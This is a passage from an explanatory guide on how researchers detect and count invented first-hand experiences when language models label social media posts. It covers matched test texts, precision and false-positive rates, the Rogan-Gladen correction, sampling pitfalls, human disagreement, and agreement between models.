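Human judges also make mistakes, though. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on whether retrieved passages supported the sentences that cited them, using answers from 45 systems. Most disagreements involved partial support. Some human judges had not read the passages carefully and marked fully supported sentences as unsupported, or occasionally the reverse. When another person and another model reviewed the disagreements, both agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the original human judge. A researcher should therefore have a second person review each disagreement, without seeing either verdict, before counting it as the model's error.

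## How are invented experiences detected and counted?

Searching for quotations can miss invented experiences, because a model may describe an experience without quoting anything, or quote real words that don't report it. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), models read young people's social media conversations and estimated how the young people would answer questionnaires about their lives. In one poor estimate, a model found supportive replies and practical help, treated them as direct evidence, and assumed a high score. The messages were real but didn't show how the young person felt about them.

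To count invented experiences, people therefore have to decide what each text reports and compare that with the model's answer.

### A test with matched texts

A researcher could measure invented experiences with sets of nearly identical posts:

1. Have at least two people label each post without seeing the model's answer, and keep those they agree contain no first-hand experience.
2. Copy each post and insert one experience, such as "Last Tuesday I missed my train because of it."
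3. Make another copy with a sentence of similar length that reports no experience of the author's, such as "Last Tuesday the council discussed it again."
4. Give every version to the model with each prompt, in separate requests.

The first step, deciding whether a text tells a story, is difficult because people disagree about it. *ARGUS* (2026) had seven people label online comments as stories or non-stories, and their agreement was only 0.40 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two coders and corrects for chance. The labellers fell into two groups with higher internal agreement, 0.50 and 0.61, and some people were consistently stricter than others.

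A narrower question, whether a post describes the user's own experience of cancer, seems easier to answer. In *Characterizing Cancer Symptom Experiences and Related Psychosocial Concerns Through Chinese Social Media* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two research assistants agreed on the answer for 357 of 400 posts (Cohen's kappa 0.784). The researcher should report disputed posts separately, because counting them as "no experience" would treat some reasonable readings as errors.

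The posts without an experience should include both plain complaints and near-misses. Two projects on mental health posts show which near-misses to expect. In *MATCHA* (2026), a model's false positives were mostly educational posts and posts for caregivers. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) found that awareness campaigns, metaphors, jokes and discussions of other people also misled a model.

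Each comparison changes one thing:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Original post and copy with an experience | Whether the model responds to the experience or only to the topic |
| Original post and copy with the other sentence | Whether added detail alone leads to a yes |
| Plain complaints and near-misses | Whether the model makes events up or misreads events in the text |
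| Label name only and definition | Whether the definition changes the model's everyday reading of the label |
| Definition with and without exclusions | Whether naming the near-misses prevents misreadings |
| Definition with and without a "none" option for evidence | Whether a required evidence field leads to invention |

If the researcher added the exclusions and the "none" option together, the test couldn't show which of them had helped.

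A fuller prompt can also spoil labels that were right. Casanova and colleagues measure this with a corruption rate, the counterpart of the rescue rate:

corruption rate = P(wrong with the fuller prompt | correct without it)

When Mistral Small 24B was given a definition of hate speech from a Twitter dataset, it corrected 73.7% of its errors but changed 21.0% of its correct labels to wrong ones. The model started with about 78% accuracy, so the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. In the matched test, each correct label changed to a wrong one on a post without an experience adds a false report of one.

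### What to count

Suppose that 100 of 2,000 posts report a first-hand experience. The model finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,900.

| | Experience in the post | No experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 90 | 95 | 185 |
| Model answers no | 10 | 1,805 | 1,815 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Three measures describe different parts of this table:

- **Recall** is the share of real experiences that the model finds: 90 / 100 = 90%.
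- **The false-positive rate** is the share of posts without an experience that the model flags: 95 / 1,900 = 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that do report an experience: 90 / 185 = 48.6%.

The model labels 94.75% of posts correctly, but more than half of its flags are wrong. A researcher who counted the flags would conclude that 9.25% of posts report an experience, almost twice the true 5%.

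This happens because posts without an experience are so common that even a small error rate produces many false flags. If half of the 2,000 posts reported an experience, the same model would flag 900 correctly and 50 wrongly, for a precision of 94.7%. A test set with many positive examples can therefore make a model look much better than it will be on the full collection. Dunivin and colleagues deliberately included extra positive cases in the 120 emails for their first test, which may be one reason so little sign of the later errors appeared in it.

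The term "false-positive rate" can mislead because some researchers, including Dunivin and colleagues, use it for the share of flagged texts that were flagged wrongly. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) also uses it this way. In the example above, that share is 51%, not 5%.

Rare labels can also lower kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. The model and the correct labels agree on 94.75% of posts, but they would agree on 86.7% by chance because most answers are no. Kappa is therefore (0.9475 − 0.8668) / (1 − 0.8668), or about 0.61. Rare labels also affect agreement between human coders. In four of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Their coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts in each study, but Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, stayed below 0.45. With 100 texts and a rare label, changing one answer can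 move alpha considerably, so researchers should also report the raw agreement and the number of positive cases.

Invented quotations need to be counted separately from wrong labels. Suppose that 20 of the 185 yes answers quote words that aren't in the post, and that 8 of those 20 posts do report an experience. The share of yes answers with invented quotations is 20 / 185, or 10.8%. This differs from the false-positive rate because it includes the 8 correct labels and leaves out wrong answers that quote nothing.

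People can then sort the 95 wrong answers into events the model misread and events it made up. They need to see the model's explanation to do this, but only after they have judged the post. Dunivin and colleagues' rater read the explanations while deciding whether the labels were right, which the team acknowledge may have biased the rater towards the model's view. Yu and colleagues hid the model's answers from their raters.

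### Correcting the estimate

If a researcher knows the model's error rates, they can correct the estimated share of posts with an experience. The observed rate combines correct and false flags:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

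true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the 2,000 posts, the formula gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is correct. But it corrects only the total. It can't identify which 95 of the 185 posts were wrongly flagged, so a researcher who wants to read or quote the flagged posts still has to check them.

The false-positive rate matters more when the feature is rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. If the true share is 0.1%, the estimate from a model with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of only 0.1% will be nearly twice that. The team therefore adjust their prompts mainly to reduce false positives. As a rule of thumb, they apply the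 correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example of the 2,000 posts, the false-positive rate is more than half the measured rate.

The correction needs a precise false-positive rate. Suppose the researcher estimates it from 200 posts without an experience, and the model flags 10 of them. The estimate is 5%, but the 95% range runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%. With recall fixed at 90%, the corrected share of posts with an experience could then be anywhere from 0.3% to 7.5%. Testing 2,000 posts without an experience and finding the same error rate would narrow the corrected share to between 3.8% and 6.0%.

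The formula also becomes unstable when recall is close to the false-positive rate, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). With a recall of 30%, a false-positive rate of 20% and an observed rate of 20.5%, the corrected rate is 5%. If the researcher estimated the false-positive rate as 19% instead, the corrected rate would be 13.6%. When recall equals the false-positive rate, the model flags posts with and without an experience equally often, and the formula divides by zero.

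Correcting an observed rate for false positives gives a negative result when the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. That study estimated its false-positive rate at 3.2%, from three false positives in 94 pairs of review comments, so a zero may only mean that the estimate was too high. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check that missed most known defects and reported none at all in one dataset, and points out that no correction can recover the true rate from a count of zero.

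### Error rates from the wrong sample

Recall and the false-positive rate must also be measured on texts like those in the full collection. Yu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to find first-person accounts of cancer, and it selected 26,086 of 338,913 posts, or 7.7%. They checked 200 posts that the model had accepted and 200 that it had rejected. In this sample, recall was 86.4% and the false-positive rate was 21.1%. Entering these figures into the formula gives an impossible true rate of about −20%.

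The result is impossible because the model had accepted half of the sample but only 7.7% of the collection. If the team chose both sets of 200 at random from all accepted and all rejected posts, about 76.5% of the accepted posts in the collection are first-person accounts, as are about 12% of the rejected ones. That implies about 57,500 first-person accounts in the collection, of which the model found about 35% (its recall). The false-positive rate would be about 2%, and roughly 6,100 of the 26,086 accepted posts would not be first-person accounts. The recall estimate is rough because it depends on 24 errors among the 200 rejected posts.

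The matched test has the same limitation. The researcher chooses how many near-misses to include, so the test's false-positive rate can help compare prompts, but the correction should instead use the rate from a random sample of the collection.

When experiences are rare, a random sample contains few of them. Dunivin and colleagues labelled 150 random emails to estimate how common each label was, and estimated precision from a larger set of positive answers they had checked. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) examines police crash reports that mention pregnancy, which make up about one in a thousand reports. It applies the correction only to a preselected group in which the rate is about a thousand times higher. This keeps false positives from outnumbering the real cases, but the preselection has to catch nearly all the real cases.

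### When people disagree too

A false-positive rate is meaningful only if each post has a right answer, which isn't always the case, as Nakamura and colleagues' study of 14 political science tasks shows. They called a text clear if two of their three human coders agreed on it, and compared each model's label with the third coder's. On tasks where the coders were more consistent overall, models matched the third coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of the others. Models also disagreed with each other more often on texts that divided people.

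For one task, the team reduced some of this disagreement by writing a new codebook with clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 (Krippendorff's alpha). Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, but two small older models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

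When some texts remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range, with all of them counted as no at the lower end and as yes at the upper end. If 80 of 2,000 posts clearly report an experience and another 60 could be read either way, between 4% and 7% of the posts report one. The basic method assumes that the labels on the clear texts are correct, so it doesn't account for invented experiences.

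The study is good evidence that disagreement with a human coder is not always a model's mistake, but it is weaker evidence about invention. The coders were the three authors, who had no training or practice round for these tasks, so a trained team might have agreed more with each other. The study also used only 100 texts per task, and a model that invented an experience in one or two of them would agree with people almost as often as a model that invented none.

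### Agreement between models

If human labels are expensive, a researcher might run the same model several times or compare several models. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) propose an eight-step audit based on such comparisons, for projects in which models both write and apply the codebook. The researcher first chooses a fixed set of texts and gives every model the same sample from which to write a codebook. Each model then labels all the texts several times, using both its own codebook and a shared one. In the remaining steps, the researcher compares the codebooks, the agreement and how often each label occurs, then decides what people should check.

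Tamme and colleagues applied the audit to 668 workplace interviews, using eight models from five companies. Given the same instructions and samples, GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 15 labels per topic, while DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 25. When a model applied its own codebook three times, average agreement between the runs ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement between models using the shared codebook was about 0.69. A model can therefore apply definitions consistently across runs but differently from other models.

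Tamme and colleagues had no human labels, so their audit can't show which model is right. They also counted two empty answers as agreement, and some answers were empty because the model had skipped a text. A test with a "none" option should record "none" separately from a missing answer. Otherwise, failed outputs will look like correct decisions not to invent anything.

Repeating a prompt exposes errors that vary from run to run, but not those that stay the same. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had small open models answer factual questions and collected 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They then tested a common error-detection method that treats variation between answers as a warning sign. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 when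 they were all the same. Larger models made fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors.

A second model can make the same error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models, the more often their wrong answers matched. Shared errors limit the value of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

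A second model is still useful. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. This is much lower than Kim and colleagues' 60%, partly because it includes questions that the second model got right.

If two models both mislabel a post on a yes-or-no question, they give the same wrong answer, so comparing them catches errors only when they are wrong about different posts. Suppose a researcher accepts a yes only if two models both give it. If the second model also has a 5% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, it will repeat about 5 of the first model's 95 false flags. If it repeats half of them, about 48 will remain. The researcher can measure this overlap only on posts that people have labelled.

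Comparing the evidence a model cites across runs may reveal more than comparing its labels. Two runs might both answer yes to the original bus-line post, one citing a wait in the rain and the other a missed appointment. The different events suggest that the model made them up. This is an inference from results on factual questions, and the comparison wouldn't help if both runs invented the same wait. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, an error that models share and repeat consistently leaves no contradiction to find.

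### Stated confidence

A researcher might instead ask the model how sure it is and have people check only the labels it is unsure of. One reason for caution is that Casanova and colleagues found that confidence hardly changed when the models had the wrong definition.

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* shows that a model's confidence can help find errors in a similar label but doesn't catch them all. People checked 600 posts that a model had flagged as disclosing personal information. Of the 376 flagged with high confidence, 45 were wrong (12.0%), compared with 92 of the 224 flagged with medium confidence (41.1%). Discarding every medium-confidence flag would have removed two-thirds of the errors, along with 132 of the 463 correct flags. Having people review those flags instead would have kept the correct ones, but either approach would have left the 45 high-confidence errors in the data.
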